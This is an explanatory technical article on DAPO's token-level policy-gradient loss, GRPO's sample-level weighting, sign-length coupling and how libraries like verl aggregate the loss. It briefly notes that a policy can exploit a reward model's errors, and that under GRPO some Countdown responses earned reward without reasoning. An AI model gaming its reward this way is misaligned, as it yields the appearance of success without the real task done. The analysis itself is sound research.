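# Token-level policy-gradient loss and overlong reward shaping in DAPO

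## What is DAPO, and which problems was it meant to fix?

DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic sAmpling Policy Optimization) is a recipe for training large language models to reason by reinforcement learning. A model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and each update makes the successful attempts more probable. ByteDance's AI research group Seed and Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research published it in March 2025. It modifies an existing algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), in a few places. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used the modified algorithm to raise a 32-billion-parameter model's score on a hard high-school mathematics competition from near 0% to 50%. Their unmodified GRPO run reached 30%.

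OpenAI and DeepSeek had already shown that reinforcement learning could produce strong reasoning models, but Yu and colleagues thought both had kept back details that other groups needed to repeat the results. The DAPO team therefore released nearly everything, including the training code, data, answer-checking program and model weights, according to its project page, ByteDance Seed's *DAPO*. The page lists the hardware as 128 Nvidia H20 GPUs.

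### Learning from checkable answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software samples one. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, and training shifts those probabilities. Mathematics problems suit this kind of training because a program can check the final answer, so nobody has to grade the reasoning. Researchers call the use of such checks as rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

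In each round of training, DAPO samples a group of G responses to a prompt, such as a competition problem. Each response has its own chain of thought and final answer. A checker compares the final answer with the reference answer and gives the response a reward of +1 if the two are equivalent and −1 otherwise. Yu and colleagues chose this rule over a reward model (a second neural network that scores responses) because a policy can learn to exploit its mistakes.

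A raw reward of +1 means little without knowing how hard the problem was. GRPO therefore converts it into an advantage, which compares the response with the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 responses are correct. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If 12 of the 16 were correct, the advantages would be about +0.58 and −1.73. An outcome therefore counts for more when it is rare, as with a correct response to a hard problem or a wrong response to an easy one.

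GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If the model generates two thousand unproductive tokens before it finds the right idea, those tokens get +1.73 too. This is a crude but deliberate simplification. The older algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), can give different tokens different advantages because it uses a separate value model to estimate how well a partial response is likely to turn out. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, dropped the value model for two reasons. The value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and compute. It is also hard to train to be accurate at every token when the only reward arrives at the last one.

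### The GRPO objective

Training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to increase the following quantity. (Engineers usually speak of the loss, which is the same expression with its sign reversed.)

$$\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1 + J_2 + \dots + J_G}{G}\right]$$

$$J_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big(\min\big(r_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)$$

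Here $o_i$ is the i-th response in the group, $|o_i|$ is its length in tokens, and $J_i$ is its contribution to the total.

The innermost quantity, $r_{i,t}$, is the probability ratio, which is the probability the current model gives to token t of response i divided by the probability the model gave it when the response was sampled. If a token had probability 0.30 at sampling and has 0.33 now, its ratio is 1.1. Sampling long responses is slow, so the software makes several updates from the same batch. The ratio is needed because, after the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that generated the responses.

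The objective multiplies the ratio by the advantage, so the sign of the advantage sets the direction of the update. A correct response has a positive advantage, so raising the ratio raises the objective, and the update makes the response's tokens more probable. A wrong response has a negative advantage, so the update makes its tokens less probable.

Clipping limits how far updates can push a token's probability. With ε = 0.2, the gradient for a token from a correct response vanishes once the token has become 20% more probable than it was at sampling. Likewise, the push to lower the probability of a token from a wrong response stops once that probability has fallen by 20%. The minimum in the formula handles tokens that have moved the wrong way. If a token from a correct response has become much less probable, the unclipped term is the smaller of the two, so the gradient remains and later updates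 can raise the probability again. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, point out that GRPO took this mechanism from PPO unchanged. GRPO replaced the source of the advantage.

The last term, $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, penalizes the distance between the current model's token probabilities and those of a frozen reference copy, typically the model before reinforcement learning. The coefficient β sets the penalty's strength.

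GRPO averages the loss first over the tokens in each response and then over the responses, so each response has equal weight regardless of its length. DAPO replaces this sample-level loss with a token-level loss, which gives each token equal weight.

### Length, the cap and entropy

The reward does not depend on length, yet responses tend to grow during this kind of training. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the best-known case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without first imitating worked solutions. Its responses lengthened steadily over the run, while its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME 2024) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The longer responses contained more checking, reflection and alternative approaches. The likely mechanism is that longer responses leave room to find and correct errors,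 so they are more often correct. Correct responses get positive advantages, and the next update makes their characteristics, including length, more common. Yu and colleagues also describe a feedback effect, in which longer responses let the model sample more complex reasoning and training then reinforces what works. They add that length can stall or fall for considerable stretches of a run.

Responses can also get longer for bad reasons. A model that slips into repetition or gibberish produces many tokens and no answer. A response ends only when the model emits an end marker, so without a limit some responses would run on almost indefinitely. In a system that waits for the whole batch to finish, the few longest responses largely determine how long each round takes. The software therefore stops generation at a set number of tokens, called the length cap.

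The cap on response length matters a good deal. *DeepSeekMath* used 1,024 tokens in early 2024. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 32,768 until step 8,200 and 65,536 afterwards. Its response length and performance both jumped at the switch, which suggests that the old cap had been limiting the model. The reward rule was also not designed for truncated responses, which reach the cap before the model has finished. They usually contain no final answer, so by default they count as wrong, even if the reasoning was sound and nearly complete.

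Besides length, people running such training track entropy, a measure of how spread out the next-token probabilities are. For one generation step, it is $-\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$, where v ranges over the tokens in the vocabulary. If two tokens each have probability 0.5, the entropy is 0.69; if one has 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is 0.056. The average over many steps measures how varied the model's output still is. When it is very low, sixteen samples for the same prompt are almost the same, so comparing them provides little information. Very high entropy often occurs with gibberish and repetition. Yu and colleagues found that entropy rose slowly as accuracy improved in their runs.

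Entropy is best treated as a warning sign rather than a measure of performance. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the correlation between entropy and performance depends heavily on the task, which makes entropy an unreliable proxy on most benchmarks. It also reports that performance can keep improving without a loss of entropy, so improvement does not always require the fall in entropy that often accompanies this training.

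### The run that stopped at 30%

The DAPO team first used plain GRPO to train Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained Alibaba model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning for reasoning. The trained model scored 30% on AIME 2024, whereas DeepSeek had reported 47% for reinforcement learning on the same base model. Several other groups had also had trouble reproducing DeepSeek's results, and the DAPO team concluded that DeepSeek's published account probably left out important details.

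That may well be right, but the 17-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because DeepSeek trained its version for over 10,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, code and science problems, whereas the DAPO team trained on mathematics alone. DeepSeek also reached a higher score at the same size, 72.6%, by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on responses generated with its larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. But 47% was a reasonable target for reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model.

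Yu and colleagues attributed the poor result to entropy collapse, reward noise and training instability. Their monitoring curves showed entropy dropping quickly under both plain PPO and plain GRPO, and the responses within some groups became nearly identical. The model's outputs had narrowed to one way of answering before many others had been sampled. By reward noise, they mainly meant the scoring of truncated responses, where any response that hits the length cap receives −1, whether its reasoning is sound or hopeless.

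Training instability is a less precise diagnosis than the other two and overlaps with them. Part of it came from a shrinking supply of useful prompts as the model improved. Part came from very long, low-quality responses, which the DAPO paper argues the sample-level loss penalised too weakly, so that entropy and length rose together. Entropy could therefore fall too low or rise too high, and a remedy for collapse would not necessarily help when it was rising. Reward curves were also an unreliable way to diagnose a run. Training reward rose fairly smoothly in most of the paper's experiments, but its final value often had little correlation with validation accuracy.

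### What the team changed

DAPO consists of four techniques:

- Clip-Higher raises the upper clipping limit, to prevent entropy collapse.
- Dynamic sampling discards prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong and samples others in their place.
- The token-level loss gives each token equal weight, so that long responses count for more than they did under GRPO.
- Overlong reward shaping covers two ways of handling responses at or near the length cap. Overlong filtering leaves truncated responses out of the loss, and soft overlong punishment subtracts a growing amount from the reward as a response approaches the cap.

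The team also removed the KL penalty. When a chat model is trained on human preferences, the penalty keeps it close to the starting model while its behaviour changes. A base model learning to write long chains of thought has to move far from its starting point, so Yu and colleagues judged the penalty unnecessary. DeepSeek kept a small penalty for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with β at 0.001 compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and replaced the reference model with the latest model every 400 steps. The DAPO paper reports no run that isolates the effect of removing the penalty.

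**Clip-Higher** raises the upper clipping limit so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster. The usual limit is proportional to a token's probability at sampling. With ε = 0.2, a token that had probability 0.01 gets no further push beyond 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has a nominal limit of 1.08, which a probability can't reach. Unusual continuations therefore become more likely only slowly, even when they lead to correct answers, while tokens that are already likely can rise to near-certainty without being clipped. As evidence, Yu and colleagues observed that the tokens stopped by the upper limit had a mean probability below 0.2. They raised the upper limit to 0.28 and left the lower at 0.2. This moves the rare token's limit only from 0.012 to 0.0128, but the difference compounds. A token that reached its limit in ten successive rounds would end at about 0.06 under the old setting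 and 0.12 under the new. They kept the lower limit because loosening it would let unlikely tokens fall towards zero and narrow the range of responses. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, a later paper, is consistent with this explanation. It traces entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages, which are the only tokens the upper limit restrains.

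**Dynamic sampling.** If the sixteen responses to a prompt are all correct or all wrong, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. All-correct groups become common as the model improves. A problem that it solves 90% of the time produces one in about 19% of cases, and a problem that it solves 99% of the time does so in about 85%. Fewer prompts in the batch then contribute to the gradient, which becomes noisier. DAPO keeps sampling new prompts until the batch is full of groups with at least one correct and at least one wrong response. The extra sampling slows training less than one might expect, because generation time depends mostly on the longest responses. In the team's comparison, the run with dynamic sampling reached the same accuracy sooner. The method also changes the mix of training problems, since those that are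 currently far too easy or far too hard for the model drop out of the batch.

### Model, data and settings

The team's main results all use Qwen2.5-32B. The training set, DAPO-Math-17K, has about 17,000 mathematics problems that the team collected from the web and official competition sites. Every answer is an integer because a program can compare integers reliably, while fractions and roots have many equivalent forms that a parser may mishandle. The team used a language model to rewrite questions whose original answers were not integers. For example, one problem had the answer $11 - 2\sqrt{6}$. The rewritten version says that the answer has the form $k - m\sqrt{n}$ and asks for $k + m + n$, which is 19.

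Each round samples 16 responses to each of 512 prompts, for a total of 8,192. The software splits these into mini-batches of 512 responses and makes 16 updates before it samples again. The model changes with each update, so all but the first update use responses from an older version of it, which is why the probability ratio and its limits matter. The optimiser is AdamW, with a learning rate that warms up over the first 20 rounds and then stays at 10⁻⁶. Generation stops at 20,480 tokens.

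For evaluation, the team ran the AIME 2024 exam 32 times and averaged the scores, sampling at temperature 1.0 with top-p 0.7 (a setting that excludes the least likely tokens). The exam has thirty problems, so each is worth 3.3 points in a single run, and averaging over 960 responses removes much of the sampling noise. The exam is still a narrow test of mathematics, and the averaging does not reduce variation between training runs. Because it is small and dates from early 2024, it probably no longer separates the strongest models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found top scores bunched together on 29 of 60 benchmarks, and older and smaller test sets tended to fare worst. But runs that score between 30% and 50% are far from the ceiling, so the exam is still usable for comparing variants of one recipe on one base model.

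## How does the token-level loss weight long and short responses?

GRPO and DAPO both compute a clipped term for every token and then add the terms up. The token-level loss changes only the weights in that sum. Let $c_{i,t}$ be the clipped term for token t of response i (the minimum in the GRPO objective, with the advantage already multiplied in), and let $T_i$ be the response's length in tokens. For one group, the objective is

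$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{G} w_i \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} c_{i,t}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of a single token in response i. The whole response then has weight $w_i T_i$.

GRPO and DAPO choose $w_i$ differently, and a third choice appeared in the same month as DAPO. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which divides by a constant L, such as the length cap, however long the responses turn out to be. With N for the total number of tokens in the group, the weights are:

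| Method | Weight of one token | Weight of one response |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO (sample-level) | $1/(G\,T_i)$ | $1/G$ |
| DAPO (token-level) | $1/N$ | $T_i/N$ |
| Dr. GRPO (fixed constant) | $1/(G\,L)$ | $T_i/(G\,L)$ |

DAPO and Dr. GRPO both give each response a total weight proportional to its length, so the relative weights within a group are the same under either method. Unlike DAPO's denominator, Dr. GRPO's doesn't change with the response lengths.

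Dividing DAPO's weight by GRPO's gives $G\,T_i/N$, which is the response's length divided by the group's mean length. A response twice as long as the mean therefore has twice the weight it had under GRPO, and one half as long as the mean has half the weight. *HISPO* (Lai-Dang and Shin, 2026) makes the same comparison for the gradient, where the weight multiplies the advantage and the probability ratio. Clipping can set a token's gradient to zero regardless of its weight.

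### Why DAPO changed the weights

*DAPO* gives two reasons for changing to a token-level loss. GRPO gives each token in a long response so little weight that the model learns little from the reasoning patterns in correct long responses. The low weight also weakens the penalty on any gibberish or repetition in incorrect ones.

Yu and colleagues also argue that if a pattern in the text raises or lowers the reward, the update should reinforce or suppress it equally, regardless of the response's length. GRPO instead gives each token of a useless repeated phrase one tenth as much correction in a 20,000-token response as in a 2,000-token one.

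The two reasons imply opposite effects on length, though. More weight on long correct responses should encourage long responses, and more weight on long wrong ones should discourage them. We can't tell from the formula alone which effect is larger, because that depends on which responses are long.

A token's effect on the model depends on its probability as well as its weight. If the model already gives a token a probability near 1, the gradient of its log-probability is close to zero, whether the advantage is positive or negative. Text stuck in a loop is often very predictable, so thousands of repeated tokens may change the model less than their combined weight suggests. The tokens just before the loop, where the model could still have continued differently, probably matter more.

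### A worked example

Suppose a group has four responses. The two correct ones have 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, and the two wrong ones have 4,000 and 10,000. Because half the group is correct, each correct response has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1. The group has 20,000 tokens in total, and the mean length is 5,000.

| Response | Advantage | Token weight, sample-level | Response weight, sample-level | Token weight, token-level | Response weight, token-level |
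|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | +1 | 0.000125 | 0.25 | 0.00005 | 0.1 |
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | +1 | 0.0000625 | 0.25 | 0.00005 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | −1 | 0.0000625 | 0.25 | 0.00005 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, 10,000 tokens | −1 | 0.000025 | 0.25 | 0.00005 | 0.5 |

The token-level loss doubles the weight of each token in the longest wrong response, from 0.000025 to 0.00005, which is consistent with DAPO's second reason for using it. But every other response loses weight, including the other wrong one, so the penalty shifts toward the longest response. The shortest correct response loses the most, with its total weight falling from 0.25 to 0.1. The correct responses' combined share of the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

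DAPO's first reason doesn't apply here, because a correct response gains weight only if it is longer than the group's mean, and neither correct response in this group is.

If we swap the signs, so that the 4,000- and 10,000-token responses are correct and the 2,000- and 4,000-token ones are wrong, the weights stay the same but the correct responses' share becomes 0.7. Half the total weight now goes to reinforcing the 10,000-token response, whereas in the first group it went to discouraging it.

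With Dr. GRPO and a constant of 20,000, every token in the example has weight 0.0000125 and the responses have weights of 0.025, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.125. The proportions match DAPO's, but the total is 0.25 instead of 1. The smaller total matters little by itself. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* notes that other constants also work and only change the size of the gradient.

Under DAPO, unlike Dr. GRPO, a response's weight depends on the lengths of the other responses in its group. Suppose the longest response had been 20,000 tokens long. Under DAPO, N would rise to 30,000 and the weight of every token in the group would fall from 0.00005 to about 0.000033, so the weight of the 2,000-token correct response would fall from 0.1 to about 0.067. Under Dr. GRPO, its weight would stay at 0.025. This dependence on the sampled lengths is probably why the *GRPO Trainer* page in the documentation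 for TRL, Hugging Face's training library, describes DAPO's formula as reducing GRPO's length bias without eliminating it.

### Sign-length coupling

The shift from 0.5 to 0.3 follows from a general rule, which Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, derived and named sign-length coupling. Suppose k of the G responses are correct and the reward takes only two values. The advantages are then

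$$\hat{A}_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

For 4 correct responses out of 16, this gives +1.73 for each correct response and −0.58 for each wrong one, as before. The advantages of the k correct responses sum to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}$, and those of the wrong responses sum to $-\sqrt{k(G-k)}$. The sample-level loss counts each response's advantage once, so the positive and negative totals always cancel, even with one correct response and fifteen wrong ones.

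The token-level loss counts each response's advantage once per token. If $\bar{T}_+$ is the mean length of the correct responses, the correct side has $k\bar{T}_+$ tokens, and their advantages add up to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}\,\bar{T}_+$. The same calculation for the wrong side gives $-\sqrt{k(G-k)}\,\bar{T}_-$. The two objectives are therefore

$$J_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{N}\left(\bar{T}_+\,\bar{\delta}_+ - \bar{T}_-\,\bar{\delta}_-\right)$$

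$$J_{\text{sample}} = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\left(\bar{\delta}'_+ - \bar{\delta}'_-\right)$$

Here $\bar{\delta}_+$ and $\bar{\delta}_-$ are averages, over each side's tokens, of the clipped term with the advantage factored out. This leaves the probability ratio unless clipping applies. The primed versions average within each response first.

So under the token-level loss, the correct side's share of the total weight is

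$$\frac{\bar{T}_+}{\bar{T}_+ + \bar{T}_-}$$

In the worked example, the mean lengths are 3,000 and 7,000, and the share is 0.3. The number of correct responses cancels out, so changing it doesn't change the share. If 4 of 16 responses are correct and the mean lengths stay the same, the correct responses contain only 12,000 of the 96,000 tokens, or 12.5%. But each of those tokens has an advantage three times as large in magnitude as that of a token in a wrong response, so the share is still 0.3.

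The derivation assumes two reward values, but DAPO's soft overlong punishment produces others. Positive and negative advantages still balance under the sample-level loss, because advantages within a group always sum to zero. Under the token-level loss, the mean lengths of the responses with positive and negative advantages become means weighted by the size of the advantages, so the lengths of the best and worst responses count most.

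In the mathematics runs that researchers have measured, wrong responses tend to be longer than correct ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tracked the gap while training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and found that wrong responses were considerably longer under the sample-level loss. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization*, also found wrong responses significantly longer, and reported that they dominated the gradient under DAPO's loss. Part of the gap probably exists because truncated responses count as wrong by default.

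But this doesn't always hold. In *Falcon Perception-HD*, Chaybouti, Dahou and colleagues (2026) trained a vision model that lists the objects in an image one after another. In a crowded scene, a good response can exceed 30,000 tokens, while a less complete one is about a tenth as long. At equal advantage, GRPO would give each token in the short list ten times the weight of a token in the long one, which discourages the model from finding more objects, so they adopted Dr. GRPO's fixed constant instead. Their case is similar to DAPO's first reason, where the long responses are the ones worth learning from.

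Liu and colleagues proposed a correction that changes the advantages but keeps the token weights equal. They compute the mean and standard deviation of the reward over all tokens in the group, so each response influences the baseline in proportion to its length. In the worked example, with rewards of +1 and −1, the mean over tokens is −0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.92. The advantages become +1.53 for each correct token and −0.65 for each wrong one, so the totals over the 6,000 correct and 14,000 wrong tokens cancel. Huang and colleagues restore the balance by averaging over the correct and wrong tokens separately before combining the two averages.

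### Which weighting is the biased one?

*Balanced Aggregation* and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* both describe some of these weightings as biased, but they use the word differently, so they disagree about Dr. GRPO.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* starts from the gradient of the expected reward. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-probability is a sum over tokens, and the standard policy gradient multiplies that sum by the advantage:

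$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{A}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right]$$

In this expression, q is the prompt, $\pi_\theta$ is the model's next-token distribution and $\hat{A}$ is the reward minus a baseline, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The expression does not divide by the response length T. GRPO's division by $T_i$ therefore biases the gradient, reinforcing short correct responses more than long ones and penalizing long wrong responses less than short ones. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, which only rescales the gradient, so it is unbiased up to a constant factor. DAPO is close to unbiased, but not exactly, because its denominator depends on the sampled lengths.

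The paper reports the same division by response length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula does not include it. It suggests that this practice may have come from pretraining, where software packs text into sequences of one fixed length. Averaging over length is harmless there because it divides every sequence's loss by the same number.

Huang and colleagues instead ask whether the correct and wrong responses in a group have equal total weight. By that standard, Dr. GRPO has the same problem as DAPO, because it weights the responses within a group in the same proportions. They classify both methods as token aggregation. GRPO meets the standard, but they fault it for giving every response equal weight regardless of how much it contains.

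Adding a constant to every response's advantage doesn't change the expected value of the gradient above, so unequal totals such as 0.3 and 0.7 need not push the model in a wrong direction on average. This policy-gradient argument assumes fresh samples, no clipping, and averaging over many groups. DAPO uses sixteen responses per prompt and makes sixteen updates from one batch, so an imbalance that would eventually average out can still harm training before then. Experiments would have to show whether it does.

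### Which tokens count towards the denominator?

DAPO's formula divides by the number of tokens in each prompt's group of responses and then averages over prompts. Every prompt therefore has equal weight in the update, as in GRPO, and the token-level loss only redistributes weight among the responses to the same prompt.

The code averages the loss differently. The DAPO team built its system on verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models. According to nano-verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running DAPO in verl, the token-level loss corresponds to the "token-mean" setting, which averages over all tokens of all responses in a mini-batch. Each DAPO mini-batch holds the equivalent of 32 groups.

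To see the difference, put the worked example in a mini-batch with one easier problem, whose four responses have 1,000 tokens each:

| | Harder problem (20,000 tokens) | Easier problem (4,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the prompt, denominator per group | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight of one token, denominator per group | 0.000025 | 0.000125 |
| Weight of the prompt, denominator per mini-batch | 0.83 | 0.17 |
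| Weight of one token, denominator per mini-batch | 0.000042 | 0.000042 |

The denominator in the code gives more weight to prompts that draw long responses and less to the others. Since harder problems usually draw longer responses, training leans towards them. The published formula doesn't have this effect, but it also doesn't fully achieve the paper's aim of treating tokens equally regardless of response length. Under the formula, a writing habit that appears in both groups gets five times as much weight per token in the easier one. Equal treatment requires the code's wider denominator.

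In both versions, all responses to a prompt share a denominator, so the balance between the correct and wrong ones depends on their mean lengths in the same way.

A prompt's weight also depends on how many of its responses are correct, through the factor $\sqrt{k(G-k)}$, which is largest when half are correct. With sixteen responses of equal length, a prompt with one correct response has 48% of the weight of an evenly split prompt. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, which lowers the figure to 23%. DAPO keeps this division, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* regards as a second bias, towards prompts that are very easy or very hard for the model.

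verl's source code now offers four ways to aggregate the loss:

| Setting | Calculation | Nearest method |
|---|---|---|
| token-mean | Sum over all tokens, divided by the token count of the mini-batch | DAPO |
| seq-mean-token-mean | Average within each response, then over responses | GRPO |
| seq-mean-token-sum | Sum within each response, then average over responses | Dr. GRPO, without the constant |
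| seq-mean-token-sum-norm | The same, divided by a constant | Dr. GRPO |

None of the four settings exactly matches the formula in the DAPO paper, because none of them groups responses by prompt. For the last setting, if the user doesn't supply a constant, verl uses the width of the array that holds the responses. Its documentation recommends a fixed value to keep the normalization consistent throughout training.

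Even with token-mean, a token's weight varies between updates. A mini-batch of 512 responses that average 3,000 tokens has about 1.5 million tokens, and one that averages 5,000 has about 2.6 million, so a token in the first has 1.67 times the weight of a token in the second. Dr. GRPO avoids this by dividing by a constant instead of the token count.

### Micro-batches and devices

A mini-batch of long responses rarely fits in memory at once, so the software splits it into micro-batches, spreads the work over many GPUs, and adds up the gradients before updating the model. Averaging the loss separately within each piece doesn't distort an average over responses as long as each piece has the same number of responses. But it can distort an average over tokens, because the pieces contain different numbers of tokens.

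NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL*, the documentation of another training library, gives an example with two micro-batches of 10 and 6 tokens. The correct procedure divides both loss sums by 16, so each token has a weight of 0.0625. Averaging within each micro-batch and then averaging the two results would give each token a weight of 0.05 in the larger micro-batch and 0.083 in the smaller one, so tokens in the smaller one would count for more. This is GRPO's length effect on a smaller scale.

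With one response per micro-batch, this error turns the token-level loss back into the sample-level loss, because each response's terms are divided by that response's length and the results are then averaged over responses. In the worked example, the weights would return from 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.25 each, even though the setting is still "token-mean". Micro-batches of one or two responses are realistic when responses run to 20,000 tokens.

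The code in the 2025 DAPO guide could have this problem. It averages over the block of tokens it receives, so it produces a true mini-batch average only if that block is the whole mini-batch or if other code corrects for the token counts. verl's current code receives the global batch's token count separately and divides each micro-batch's sum by it. It then multiplies by the number of parallel workers to offset the averaging of gradients across them. If the global count is missing, the program stops with an error when several workers are running. With a single worker, it uses the local count instead, so the old behaviour is still possible. verl's *Trainer Interface* (2025) states that the function is meant to make the loss independent of how the work is split across devices.

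Other libraries correct the problem to different degrees. NVIDIA's code automatically passes the global token count to the loss function. Swift's *Loss Types* page defines its DAPO loss with the token count across all parallel processes. This accounts for the split across devices, but the formula doesn't cover micro-batches that one device handles in turn. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* warned that when users accumulate gradients over several batches, the library counts the tokens in each batch separately instead of across all of them.

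*Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical reasoning model trained with the token-level loss, notes the same caveat: the loss was normalized over only the local batch, so results vary slightly with the local batch size even if the effective batch size stays constant. The variation may well have been slight in that case, but it would be larger with fewer responses per device and more uneven lengths. Comparing token-level and sample-level loss under those conditions would tend to understate the difference between them.

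## Does the token-level loss make responses longer or shorter?

Published results conflict. Yu and colleagues report in *DAPO* that the sample-level loss caused an unhealthy rise in response length and entropy, which the token-level loss limited. Lian (2025) found in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* that DAPO's responses were consistently longer than GRPO's, and attributed the difference to the token-level loss.

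Two other studies bear on the question. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which weights the responses in a group in the same proportions as DAPO. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compared GRPO's and DAPO's averaging directly. The four comparisons used different models and tasks, and two of them changed more than the averaging:

| Study | Model | Training task | Length cap | What else differed | Effect of equal token weights |
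|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | Qwen2.5-32B | Competition mathematics | 20,480 tokens | Nothing named | Less growth in length and entropy |
| Lian | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Countdown, an arithmetic game | 2,048 tokens in evaluation, none stated for training | KL penalty, upper clipping limit | Longer responses |
| *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* | Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH competition problems | Left to the released code | Division by the standard deviation | Less growth in length, shorter wrong responses |
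| *On the Optimal Reasoning Length* | Qwen3-1.7B-Base and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DAPO-Math-17K | 8K and 16K tokens | Nothing | Smaller length gap between wrong and correct responses on the first model |

### DAPO's length and entropy curves

*DAPO* plots entropy and average response length over training under each loss. Both rise in the sample-level run, which Yu and colleagues attribute to that loss's weak penalty for gibberish and repetition in long responses. The rise in entropy is better evidence of gibberish than of repetition, because a model that is repeating itself is usually quite certain of its next token.

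The DAPO paper says only that the token-level loss makes response length increase "more healthily". It doesn't claim that the loss makes responses short, and responses also lengthen over the full DAPO run.

The paper does not list the settings of the two runs. In its results table, the token-level loss comes after overlong filtering, Clip-Higher and the soft overlong punishment, so both runs probably included all three. If so, Clip-Higher was already keeping entropy up and the punishment was discouraging responses near the length cap, so adding the token-level loss to plain GRPO might have a different effect. The curves also combine correct and wrong responses, so they can't show that long wrong ones caused the rise.

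### Short answers in the Countdown game

Lian trained a small instruction-tuned model with rewards only from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. Under GRPO, responses became shorter as Lian weakened the KL penalty, and some earned the reward without containing any reasoning. DAPO's responses were longer, but the length curves appear in separate charts, with GRPO's sorted by KL coefficient and DAPO's by group size.

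Standard DAPO also has no KL penalty and a higher upper clipping limit (Clip-Higher), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the averaging rule. The missing KL penalty probably doesn't explain the difference, because weakening the penalty made GRPO's responses shorter. Removing it also made DAPO's responses noticeably shorter with two responses per group. Clip-Higher could still have contributed.

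Lian suggests that the token-level loss provides feedback at each step, and that the model therefore writes longer responses to collect more reward. The formula adds no reward for extra tokens, so it gives no reason to expect this.

Lian's stronger explanation is that dividing by length favours short correct responses, so the model can learn to skip the working. Lian also found that a larger reward for properly structured answers countered the shortening.

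### Why wrong responses may grow under GRPO

Dividing by length also penalizes long wrong responses less than short ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that this explains some of the growth in length that other researchers took as a sign of better reasoning.

In its main experiment, responses grew longer under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO as the training reward rose. When the reward began to level off, GRPO's responses kept getting longer, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. Wrong responses were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO across five mathematics benchmarks. In the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy and length also rose together under GRPO, and Dr. GRPO limited the increase in length.

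Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation, which may explain part of this. Without that division, problems that the model rarely solves have less influence on the update. Those problems probably get long responses, so reducing their influence could limit response length on its own.

A small measurement in *R$^2$PO* (2026) fits the account. On 100 grade-school problems, wrong responses averaged 281 tokens before training and 295 after 100 steps of GRPO, while correct ones stayed at 212. But the set of wrong responses changes as a model improves. If training fixes the easier problems first, the remaining errors come from harder ones, and the average length of wrong responses can rise even if responses to each individual problem don't get longer.

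DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO, fits less well. An appendix to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* compares its responses with those of its base model, measuring the length of the text:

| | Base model | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Wrong responses | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

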